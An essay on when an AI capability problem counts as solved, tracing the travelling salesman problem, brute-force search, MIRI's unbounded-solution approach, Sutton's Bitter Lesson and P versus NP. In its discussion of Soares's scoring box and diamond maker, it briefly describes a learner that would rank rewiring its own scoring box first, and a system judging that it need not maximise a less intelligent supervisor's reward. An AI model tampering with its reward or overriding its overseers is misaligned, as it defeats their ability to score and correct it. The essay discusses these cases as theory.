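# When an AI Capability Problem Counts as Solved: Solutions in Principle and Practical Training Recipes

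## The question and the terms it needs

An AI capability is something an artificial system can do, such as playing chess, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. Computer scientists often know a program that would provide a capability given unlimited computing power long before anybody can build a practical system that provides it. Building the practical system sometimes takes decades, and sometimes nobody has managed it yet. Researchers have no agreed name for a problem that has only the first kind of solution, and some call it solved.

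Combinatorial search is the usual example. It means finding an acceptable arrangement or sequence among possibilities whose number multiplies with each added element, as when a registrar timetables exams or a player plans a line of moves. One person says combinatorial search is solved, because the program is a few lines long: list every possibility, test each one, and stop at one that passes. Another replies that this takes an enormous amount of computation, and that nobody knows how to train a system to do it well. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) treat it as well known that any combinatorial problem can be solved given enough time. They also say it is a major challenge to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to exploit the structure of such problems.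 The two speakers can therefore both be right. They disagree about what "solved" means and, underlying that, about whether knowing the slow program brings anyone closer to a fast one.

### The shortest round trip

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits each city in a set once and returns to the start, given the distance between every pair of cities.

From a fixed starting city among n cities, there are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after, and so on, which gives (n − 1)! orderings. Each route has the same length in reverse, so only (n − 1)!/2 distinct tours need measuring. Exhaustive search, or brute force, means measuring every one. Suppose a computer measures 10^18 tours a second, which is about the number of arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform in a second.

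| Cities | Distinct tours | Time to check every tour | Time for the 1962 method, at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 trillionths of a second | 0.1 trillionths of a second |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 0.06 seconds | under a billionth of a second |
| 33 | 1.3 × 10^35 | 4 billion years | 9 millionths of a second |
| 60 | 7 × 10^79 | 2 × 10^54 years | 70 minutes |

The 33-city row comes from a 1962 contest in which Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 American locations (Cook, 2017, *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*). Cook estimates that checking every tour would take 28 trillion years on the fastest supercomputer of 2009, though the computer speed and tour count he gives imply a figure closer to 3 trillion. Claude Shannon made a similar calculation for chess in 1950.

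Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, devised the method in the last column. For each subset of the cities and each possible last city in it, the program stores the length of the shortest path that starts at the starting city, visits the whole subset and ends at that last city. It builds the entries for larger subsets from those for smaller ones, so it never lists the tours. The work grows in proportion to n^2 × 2^n, which is far less than listing every tour but still too much when there are many cities. On the same machine, 100 cities would take some 400 million years, and even 60 cities need a table of about 7 × 10^19 entries, more than any computer can hold in memory. Stoian (2024), in *TSP Escapes the Curse*, slightly improved the running time, the first improvement in sixty years. The 2^n factor was still the best general guarantee in August 2026, according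 to *Solve weighted TSP in O((2-ε)^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

People solved large examples anyway. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson of the RAND Corporation found a tour of 49 American cities by hand in a few weeks and proved that no shorter one exists. Their approach grew into the cutting-plane method, which is the basis of the solver Concorde.

The method starts from a looser problem. Each link between two stops gets a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link, 0 means it does not, and fractions are allowed. The values at each stop must sum to two, since a traveller arrives once and leaves once. The values of the links leading out of any group of stops, short of the whole set, must sum to at least two, which prevents the route from splitting into separate loops. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, then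 finds the minimum total length under these rules. Every tour satisfies the rules, so this minimum is a lower bound on the length of any tour. The solver raises the bound by repeatedly adding rules that every tour satisfies but the current fractional answer does not. When progress stalls, it splits the problem, for example into tours that use a particular link and tours that do not. Once the bound equals the length of a tour already found, the solver has proved that tour the shortest without measuring every other tour individually.

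The results are surprising given the table. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports that in 2025 a team including William Cook and Keld Helsgaun finished computing a provably shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars, the largest road-map example so far. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. The work took three months and used 44 processor-years, according to a rough estimate in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. At a few US cents per processor-hour, a common cloud price, that would cost between ten and twenty thousand dollars. The overall record is still a chip-layout problem of 85,900 points, solved in 2006, which took about 136 processor-years according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*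 reports that a desktop computer solved a tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds.

The time an exhaustive search would take is a very poor guide to how long a problem takes to solve. But a solver's success on one example doesn't guarantee success on the next. The Korean search needed only 2,121 subproblems, while an earlier search for a tour of 49,687 British pubs needed 557,271, and the team asks whether it got lucky. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs hard examples, including some made of points on an ordinary flat map. On these examples, the number of no-separate-loops rules that the method needs grows exponentially with the number of stops, and so does Concorde's solving time.

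### Terms for trained systems

People wrote the Concorde program by hand, but most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over many examples or attempts, until the outputs score well on a chosen objective. Run-time computing is the computation the finished system uses to answer a question, for instance to write out a long chain of reasoning before responding.

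A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and developers use FLOP to measure the computation in a training run. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^24.

A function is representable by a network if some setting of the weights would compute it, and learnable if a practical training procedure finds such a setting. For example, a network might be able to represent an excellent search procedure that no training method ever finds.

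A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Exhaustive search needs one to recognise the right answer among the possibilities it lists. Anyone can confirm in moments that a route visits every stop and measures under 100 miles, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be much harder, as the tour of 24,978 places in Sweden showed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Helsgaun found the route in March 2003 and that by June the lower bound was 69 units short of its length of 855,597. The two met only in May 2004, fourteen months after the route was found and after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing. Several entrants in the 1962 contest also sent in the optimal tour when apparently nobody in the country could have proved it optimal.

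### Five things that "solved" can mean

The literature has no standard scale for how close a capability problem is to being solved, so this comparison uses its own working scale, given below.

1. No known program. Nobody can write down a program that would succeed even with unlimited computing. A computer with no limits could list every possible novel of 300 pages, but nobody has written the test that would pick out the best.
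2. Solved in principle. Someone knows a program that would give the right answer with unlimited computing. Some authors call this an unbounded solution. Checking every tour of 60 cities belongs here.
3. Known but out of reach. Someone knows a method and can put a finite figure on its cost, and the figure exceeds present means without being absurd. The 1962 method on 80 cities would run for about 245 years on the imaginary machine above, if the machine had the memory.
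4. Known path. Someone can specify a series of steps, feasible with present technology and at a payable cost, that should produce the ability. Where the steps consist of a model, data, an objective and a training method, the path is a training recipe.
5. Solved in practice. A working system shows the ability at a cost that someone will pay, as Concorde does for the 383 peaks.

The difference between "in principle" and "out of reach" is one of degree, since even 2 × 10^54 years is finite. The distinction is still useful because better hardware can close a gap of a few orders of magnitude but not a gap of fifty.

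A faster method can still leave a problem solved only in principle. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which on-off switches must be set to satisfy a list of conditions. The hypothesis holds that the time for the worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Both companies reported that they had checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies mathematical deductions. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the new algorithm beats naive search only from about ten million switches upward. Naive search tries every setting, which for just 100 switches would take 40,000 years at 10^18 settings a second. With ten million switches the number of settings has about three million digits, so the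 puzzle is still solved only in principle at the size where the new method becomes faster. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-authored the hypothesis and is helping to organise an independent review of the proofs, told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

People use the word "solved" for every status except the absence of a program, and most of the examples here come from the travelling salesman problem. Karl Menger meant solvable in principle when he wrote in 1930 that the problem is "of course solvable by finitely many trials". Theorists count an algorithm as good if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, though an algorithm can meet this standard and still be impractical. As Cook remarks, n^1000 would qualify but would be no help with 100 cities. An engineer who says that a problem is solved and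 only the engineering remains means that the path is known. The Waterloo team announced that it had solved a travelling salesman problem when it had a tour and a proof. Cook belongs to that team, yet his book says that the odds are against anyone ever fully solving the travelling salesman problem, by which he means finding a fast method that works for every possible set of cities.

Cook's two usages show that whether a task counts as solved depends on the stated size and standard, which people often overlook. Helsgaun's software found a tour of the Korean bars within 0.1 percent of the optimum about an hour after he received the data. For a dispatcher who wants a good route, that solved the problem in practice, although proving the optimum took until March.

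In the opening dispute, the first speaker means "solved in principle" and the second denies that there is a known path. Nate Soares draws a different distinction, between open problems for which we have no program and those for which we have one that needs unlimited computing power.

### What hangs on the word

Research priorities depend on whether a problem counts as solved. If search is solved and only needs more computing power, it makes sense to wait for cheaper computers and tune the code. If it is open, someone has to find a new idea. The record of travelling salesman solvers favours the second view, at least for this problem. The 49-city result, worked out by hand, stood for seventeen years while electronic computers spread and improved, and when Held and Karp broke it in 1971, they reached only 64 cities. Much larger gains came after researchers returned to the RAND approach and added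 new families of rules, reaching 318 cities in 1980 and 2,392 in 1987.

Forecasts also depend on what "solved" means. *A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts from early 2025, predicts that much longer chains of reasoning would not lead to mathematics "being solved". By late October 2026, GeekWeek had reported hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results from OpenAI, in addition to the announced disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. To score the prediction, a reader has to choose a meaning for the forecaster. The prediction failed if "solved" means that a system can settle well-known open questions, but not if it means that a system can settle any question put to it.

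What counts as "solved" matters most in claims about what AI can never do. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that even superhuman systems will struggle with everyday planning, because such planning includes problems with no known efficient general method. It says, for example, that finding out whether there is a better route for eight errands around town takes exponential time. But eight errands starting and ending at home allow only 20,160 different tours, and a phone could check them all in well under a second. The fact that computing time grows quickly with the number of errands doesn't show that a particular small case is hard. A commenter on the post raises a different objection, that a language model doesn't have to do the search itself because it can recognise the type of problem and call a solver. That answers the claim if "AI" includes the tools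 a model can call, but it leaves open whether anyone can train a network to search well unaided.

The claim also fails for larger cases. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (November 2026) reported that the OpenAI model had proved optimality for three open problems from MIPLIB, a standard library of hard optimisation tasks, in 11 to 34 minutes each. Some members of the public made the same mistake in 1962, when they wrote to Procter & Gamble to say that its 33-city contest was impossible. Three mathematicians had solved a 49-city problem by hand eight years earlier.

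## The argument over whether an unlimited-computing solution counts

Anyone who works on the travelling salesman problem can write a program that would eventually solve it, but for some abilities nobody can write even a slow program. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think that a person who can write the slow program has understood the task, while others think the slow program leaves out the only hard part.

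### Soares's box and the Jupiter-sized computer

Nate Soares argued for the slow program in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. He explained that MIRI's three researchers looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example with unlimited computing power.

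Soares divides the open problems of AI into those with a known solution in principle, which researchers still need to make practical, and those that nobody knows how to solve even by brute force. He wrote that most of the field works on the first kind, and that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a powerful tool for that work. MIRI chose to work on the second kind.

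Soares counts vision and language among the problems with a brute-force solution. His example is an indestructible box that outputs a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, scores them for accuracy and then starts again. He says we know how to write a program that would get very good at answering the questions, a limited version of Marcus Hutter's idealised learner AIXI. The program treats every possible computer program, up to some level of complexity, as a guess about how the box works. It throws out guesses that conflict with what the box has done, gives simpler guesses more weight, and picks the answers that the remaining guesses predict will score best. If the box outputs conversations instead of pictures, the same program learns to answer questions about conversations.

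Soares claimed only that language was solved in principle. In the same passage he wrote that language processing was nowhere near solved in a practical sense, and that a brute-force solution doesn't get you very far in the real world.

The box has to be indestructible because the learner runs each guess only to see what score it predicts, and never examines what happens inside the guess. If breaking the box open and rewiring it would produce the top score, the learner would rank that plan first.

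Making diamond is different because no box supplies a score. Soares imagines a Jupiter-sized computer that runs Python programs and has access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The program would have to model the world, predict how the world would change under each plan, and measure the diamond in each predicted future. But the brute-force learner's models are opaque programs that output sensory data. No part of them is labeled "carbon atom", so the programmer can't write the code that measures the diamond. The label would also have to stay correct when the system revises its physics, since the system might begin with a model of the world made of atoms and later discover protons, neutrons and electrons.

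*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, poses the same challenge under easier conditions. The diamond maker has unlimited computing power and a processor sealed off from the world, and it faces no rival agents like itself. Even so, the page lists the problem as open.

One could try to restore the score by having a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamond. The brute-force learner would then apply. Soares accepts that this is much easier, but objects that the correct behaviour for a highly intelligent system won't always be to maximise a signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor.

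Vision and language have brute-force solutions because Soares assumes a box that already holds the right answers and can score attempts against them. The same short program would learn chess or translation from a different box, and it contains nothing about vision, language or chess. The claim that we could brute-force vision therefore means little more than that somebody could score the attempts. The same claim about the travelling salesman problem is stronger, because that brute-force program includes its own test, which only adds up distances.

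### What the slow program is supposed to teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, says an unlimited-computing solution helps by making people less confused about the problem. In his Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, one character argues that people who couldn't solve a problem even with infinite computing power don't yet understand what work they are trying to do. Once they can describe a program that would solve it with that much power, they understand the work and can look for an efficient way to do it. As an example, Yudkowsky contrasts Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in the 1830s that no machine could play chess, with Claude Shannon, who in 1950 could describe a program that would play it perfectly.

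This is a weaker claim than "search is solved". The same character denies that the remaining work is "a matter of mere lowly efficiency" and agrees that it may take a conceptual revolution. So Yudkowsky would side with neither speaker in the opening dispute about combinatorial search. He thinks the slow program is a real achievement, but that the fast one might still be fifty years away.

Yudkowsky also warns that a solution of this kind, which he calls an unbounded solution, can mislead by simplifying away the hard part of the problem. Suppose the problem is how an AI could build a successor and be confident that it will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But a system has to be larger than any system it simulates exactly, so this AI could approve only successors weaker than itself. The simulation avoids the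 interesting question, which was how to trust a system without being able to predict its every move. Yudkowsky says that one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. He recommends stating exactly what the bad solution left out and making that a new requirement.

An undefined term can also make a formula look complete when the hard part is missing. Suppose an agent's actions might damage its own hardware. A theorist can write that the agent maximises its expected reward plus a term for the value of its actions' effects on that hardware. Nobody could write the program, because nobody has said how to compute the added term. Yudkowsky compares this to a programmer who builds the board display and move entry for a chess game, uses random numbers for the goodness of each move, and only at the end finds out that he has no idea how to calculate goodness.

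In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a repost of the same dialogue, the user gjm raised the further difficulty that "unlimited computing" covers very different amounts. Someone who starts with no idea how to do something might first learn to do it with infinite computing, then with a finite but absurd amount, then with a computer made from all the matter in the universe, then with several orders of magnitude more computing than we have, and finally on realistic hardware. The commenter suggested that each of these steps may take a comparable advance in understanding. Shannon's perfect chess program needs only finite computing, and he also described a cut-down version that real machinery could run, though badly. The idealised learner in the dialogue needs infinite computing, so it is only one step beyond having no idea how to solve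 the problem.

Nobody has measured the size of these steps, but the 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem fits gjm's suggestion, because it required a real idea and still could not solve the problem for 60 cities in practice.

### Sorting a list by trying every order

Another commenter, John_Maxwell, doubted that chess was a fair example, because practical chess programs resemble the one that assumes unlimited computing. He offered sorting instead. With unlimited computing, you can sort a list by trying every possible order until you find the sorted one.

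A list of 30 names has about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second could need more than eight million years. Merge sort, a standard method, splits the list into halves, sorts each half in the same way, and combines them by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes first. It needs at most 119 comparisons for 30 names. Nobody would arrive at merge sort by speeding up the program that tries every order, because the two methods have almost nothing in common.

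The commenter Optimization Process replied that even the wasteful program is a huge step up from not understanding sorting well enough to sort a list at all. This is partly right, because the program includes a test for whether a list is in order, and without that test you couldn't tell whether merge sort worked. But the rest of the program is a loop over all the possibilities, which is much the same for every problem, so whatever anyone learns from writing the program comes from writing the test.

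I think the two sides talk past each other because they have different kinds of tasks in mind. Soares and Yudkowsky are thinking of tasks like making diamond, where nobody can write a test for success and writing one would be a breakthrough. John_Maxwell is thinking of tasks like sorting, where the test was obvious from the start. The test is also obvious for finding a short tour and for most other combinatorial search.

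### Efficiency as the problem itself

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued the opposing view in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that knowing how to test something doesn't mean knowing how to construct it. They set aside imaginary machines that could search an exponentially growing tree without slowing down, because every real person and computer has scarce resources. Under those limits, they said, intelligence means choosing wisely what to do next, so as to generate good candidates early.

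They also said this is possible only if the candidates follow some pattern, the system can detect it, and the generator behaves differently depending on what the system detects. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no searcher could do better than any other except by luck. Given the equation AX + B = CX + D, for example, a program could try one number after another for X. It could also subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, which would give the answer without a single wrong attempt.

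Their more striking example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover it exactly, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. A brute-force program would try every arrangement. But no arrangement can work, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Newell and Simon would rate a system that found this argument highly for intelligence, whereas the brute-force program reaches the same answer without it.

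Simon called the general idea bounded rationality, meaning that people and machines choose as well as they can with limited knowledge and computing power. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) applied it to a game whose rules already determine the best play. They wrote that the difficulty of chess is computational, and that the only nontrivial theory of the game is a theory of how to choose moves with the computing power available. In their view, assuming unlimited computing removes the problem that a theory of chess should address.

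Two later definitions also treat intelligence as making good use of limited resources. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines it as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, a machine with unlimited computing power isn't a perfect example of intelligence, because its computing resources are never insufficient. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning test, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His main formula accounts for prior knowledge and experience but not computing power, so a system that needed very few examples but an enormous amount of computing power could score well, though it would not have satisfied Simon.

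Soares agreed that the practical problem was hard and unsolved, so none of this refutes him. The disagreement is over whether to start with the unlimited-computing case. Soares thinks people should usually understand it before they try to build a practical solution, but two commenters on his post argued that it can send them in the wrong direction.

Kaj_Sotala used the diamond problem as his example. A system with infinite computing can keep one true model of the world at the lowest level and derive everything else from it. When that model changes, the programmer has to work out what corresponds to carbon atoms in the new one. A system with limited computing would instead keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them as needed. The programmer's problem would then be to keep the concept of a carbon atom matched across those models. Sotala expected that anyone who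 built a general AI would have to solve that problem anyway, probably by experiment.

The other commenter, jacob_cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, where a working system consists of many special approximations and nobody bothers to prove that one is best. Soares answered that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have said the same thing. They would have been wrong, he wrote, because Judea Pearl and others later found a general theory of reasoning under uncertainty that replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He said neural networks were the first thing to replace expert systems across most of the field, and developments over the following decade support him on that point.

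### A table that could hold every conversation

Philosophers have argued over a more extreme unlimited-computing solution since the 1980s. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block asked whether two systems could behave identically, whatever anyone said to them, while only one was intelligent. His example was a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a person or a program. The machine stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its half reads like the words of a sensible person. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the present one has and types the next line.

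Block concluded that intelligence depends on a system's internal processing, since this machine would talk like a person while only looking things up. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour alone shows this.

The table would be enormous but finite. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 different strings of just 100 characters, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson builds his argument on the fact that the table is finite. He assumes, generously, that two people would never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one had decided that the other was conscious. A finite table can then hold the right reply to every possible conversation history. Anyone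 who thinks that a computer could never pass the test can therefore object only to the table's size.

Aaronson argues that an objector has to make a claim about resources. The objector might speculate that any program able to pass the Turing test needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the conversation, so that little can improve on the lookup table. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this and saw little hope of proving it even if it were true. He also reports a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai that is closer to the subject of this report: an efficient program may exist, but finding it would take exponential resources. In neural network terms, the ability would be representable but not learnable.

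A program's size might also bear on whether it has a mind. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment is meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test and understand nothing. Many critics replied that Searle had encouraged readers to picture something like the giant table. They argued that a compact program would be different, because we could explain how something so small answers so well only by supposing that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. If the critics are right, whether a program with a given behaviour has a mind depends on whether it is small or exponentially large. Aaronson calls this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more dismissive of tables, pointing out that a table merely uses memory to save computing. It argues that code which mostly computes rather than solves is irrelevant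 to the philosophy of mind.

Another weakness of the table, for the narrower question of whether a capability counts as solved, is that nobody knows how to fill it in. A program could list every possible conversation, but it would then need a test to pick out the sensible ones. Block simply supposes that the selection has happened, and Soares's box would supply the test only because he put it there. Aaronson shows that a program exists, which is enough for his purpose, but "solved in principle" requires that someone knows the program. The lookup table therefore leaves conversation in the same position as the best possible novel, with a list of candidates and no test for choosing among them.

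### Sutton's third position

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, values methods that improve with more computing power, regardless of their elegance or what they cost to run today. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computing power are by far the most effective in the long run, because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He says researchers tend to work as if the supply of computing were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the task. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them using a general method and far more computing. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

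He gives four cases. In chess and Go, programs based on large-scale search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game, and learning through self-play was also important in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later took this trend further. In vision, researchers had written programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks perform much better with only a few general assumptions built in, such as using the same pattern detector at every position in the image.

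If Sutton is right, a general method that needs a lot of computing can itself lead to a practical solution, and it makes sense to keep improving it while computers get faster. His chess example counts against Newell and Simon in particular. In 1976 they called it an important empirical finding that brute-force chess looked much less promising than it once had, though they acknowledged that theory didn't rule it out. In 1997 a search-based machine beat the world champion.

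But the argument only works for methods whose results improve fast enough as computing gets cheaper, and exhaustive search usually improves too slowly. Going from 60 cities to 61 multiplies the number of tours by 60, and the next city multiplies it by 61. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle one more city in the same time by exhaustive search, or nine more with the 1962 method. Neither program is a path in Sutton's sense, however general it is.

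The travelling salesman record also fits Sutton's lesson badly, because the great gains came from rules that people worked out and built into the solver, the kind of human insight he says gets overtaken. He chose his four examples himself, and in each a program could succeed by outperforming its rivals, without proving that its answers were the best possible. His lesson may apply much better to winning a game or recognising a face than to proving that a route is the shortest.

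### Language and vision since 2015

Both of Soares's brute-force examples have since become practical. Computer vision had already made much progress when he wrote. Seven years after his post, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone with a web browser could hold a long conversation with a program. If knowing the unlimited-computing solution helps people find a practical one, its influence should be visible in these two cases.

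There is little evidence that unlimited-computing solutions have influenced practical AI work. Soares points out that the founders of Google DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, on solving reinforcement learning problems in principle, as one of four signs that the time was ripe to work on general AI. Against this, cannell compared mentions of AIXI on two forums and found a great many on LessWrong, where he was writing, but only one on Reddit's machine-learning board. Counting forum posts is a crude way to measure influence. Still, Sutton's history of speech and vision doesn't mention the brute-force theory, and credits progress to statistical learning and cheaper computing.

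The theory also assumed a way to score every answer, which Soares's box provides, but no such box existed for conversation. The people who built language models instead used text that people had already written. They had the network predict the next word and scored it on the word that actually came next, which gave them an enormous supply of scored questions at almost no cost. Later they paid people to compare the model's answers and trained it on those judgments too. They had to find a type of network that learns well from such data at an affordable price. These choices make up the training recipe, and nobody could have derived them from the program that tries every hypothesis.

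Soares's expectation of what the answer would look like hasn't held up well either. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world, and strongly expected an explanation of a well-understood method. He also raised the possibility that the programmer would say it was just a big neural net trained for a long time, and asked cannell whether that was his view. That alternative was much nearer the truth, since today's developers can describe their training procedure in detail but can only partly explain what the trained network does. Another commenter in that discussion wrote that nobody sincerely believed that superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was right around the corner, a remark that a reader in 2025 called deeply ironic.

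Soares can fairly reply that he never said capabilities came from theory. In the same post, he wrote that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far with no formal understanding of probability theory. He thought they would have had a harder time making their systems highly reliable, and reliability was MIRI's concern. He had also correctly classed deep learning as a tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force, and it then succeeded at language and vision.

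The theory also got the general approach right. Its ideal learner starts with no grammar and no theory of vision. It takes in data, receives a score or sees what comes next, and keeps whatever predicts best. Language models do something similar with limited computing. A person who took the brute-force solution seriously in 2015 had reason to expect, correctly, that a general learner with a good source of scores would beat hand-written rules.

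I find this convincing as an account of which problems training was likely to solve, but it doesn't cover when training would solve them or what resources that would take. Ray Solomonoff published the idealised theory of prediction in 1964. The theory was as true then as in 2022, so a forecaster who relied on it alone could have been wrong by half a century.

He wrote that people who can't say how they would write a program for a Jupiter-sized computer probably aren't ready to design a practical approximation. This is his boldest claim, and it is still untested. Language and vision can't settle it, because both had a brute-force solution before they had a practical one. A fair test needs a problem with no brute-force solution, such as his diamond maker. The researcher Alex Turner has proposed training an agent so that it comes to value diamonds. Soares objected that the result would be an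 unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, and in the discussion under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* Turner answered that he hadn't claimed to solve diamond maximisation. The two tasks are different. If someone trained a system to run a diamond factory well, its owners would reasonably say that diamond-making was solved, but nobody would yet know how to write a program that goes on making diamond after its picture of physics has changed.

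## What theorems say about search that always succeeds

AI researchers have long known that trying every possible answer works on any problem that comes with a test. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed seven topics for the workshop that gave the field its name. Under the fourth, the size of a calculation, they wrote that if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid, one way to solve the problem is to try all possible answers in order. They called this method inefficient, but noted that excluding it would require a criterion for efficiency. Such a criterion required a theory of the complexity of functions, on which Shannon and McCarthy had only partial results.

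They thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. For language, at least, they badly underestimated the shortage of machine capacity. An IBM 704, a leading machine of the time, did about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken it about 260 trillion years.

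Six years later, Minsky made both halves of the argument in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He considered well-defined problems, which have a systematic way to decide when a solution is acceptable. "In one sense all such problems are trivial," he wrote, because a blind search through all the possibilities will eventually find any solution that exists, and is usually easy to program. But for any problem worthy of the name, he added, the search takes too long to be useful. He put a complete search of checkers at 10^40 move choices and one of chess at 10^120. Even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search chess. With 10^68 particles each taking 10^24 steps a second, it would need about 3 × 10^20 years.

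Minsky also saw that a better test doesn't by itself make a search faster. A device that can tell which of two failed attempts came closer helps only if the searcher can use the comparison to pick the next attempt, which requires knowing how the possibilities relate to one another. Where small adjustments have small effects, a program can improve its answers step by step, and the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism of this kind would produce an efficient, general problem-solver. He expected that across most of the search space of a hard problem, a small change would either do nothing or change everything. Developers now train networks by a form of hill-climbing over billions of weights, and it has worked much better than he expected.

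### A measure of efficiency

Kurt Gödel asked the founders' question more precisely in March 1956, in a letter to John von Neumann, who was ill with cancer. Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a given formula has a proof of length n. It could try every string of n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n^2, he wrote, the machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Nobody knows whether von Neumann read the letter, and it became widely known only in 1988.

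In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed counting an algorithm as practical if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Cobham noted that the choice of machine hardly matters, since a program that takes polynomial time on one ordinary computer also does so on another. Edmonds wrote that in practice the difference between polynomial and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite. By that standard, a problem isn't solved just because a finite search would settle it.

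Suppose an organiser wants to divide 60 people into pairs so that partners live as close together as possible. There are about 3 × 10^40 ways to pair them. Edmonds published a method that takes roughly n^4 steps for n people, or about 13 million steps for 60. There are also a huge number of possible round trips through 60 cities, but nobody has found a comparable method for finding the shortest one.

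P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a set of cities has a round trip of under 100 miles is in NP, because a program can quickly add up the distances on a proposed route. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a polynomial-time method for one logic problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Leonid Levin found much the same result independently in the Soviet Union, and in 1972 Richard Karp showed that the travelling salesman problem and many others share this property. These problems are now called NP-complete, and either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none of them does.

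Most researchers believe that P and NP are different classes, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). A problem known to be in NP can later be proved to be in P as well. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur, India, proved that it is also in P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

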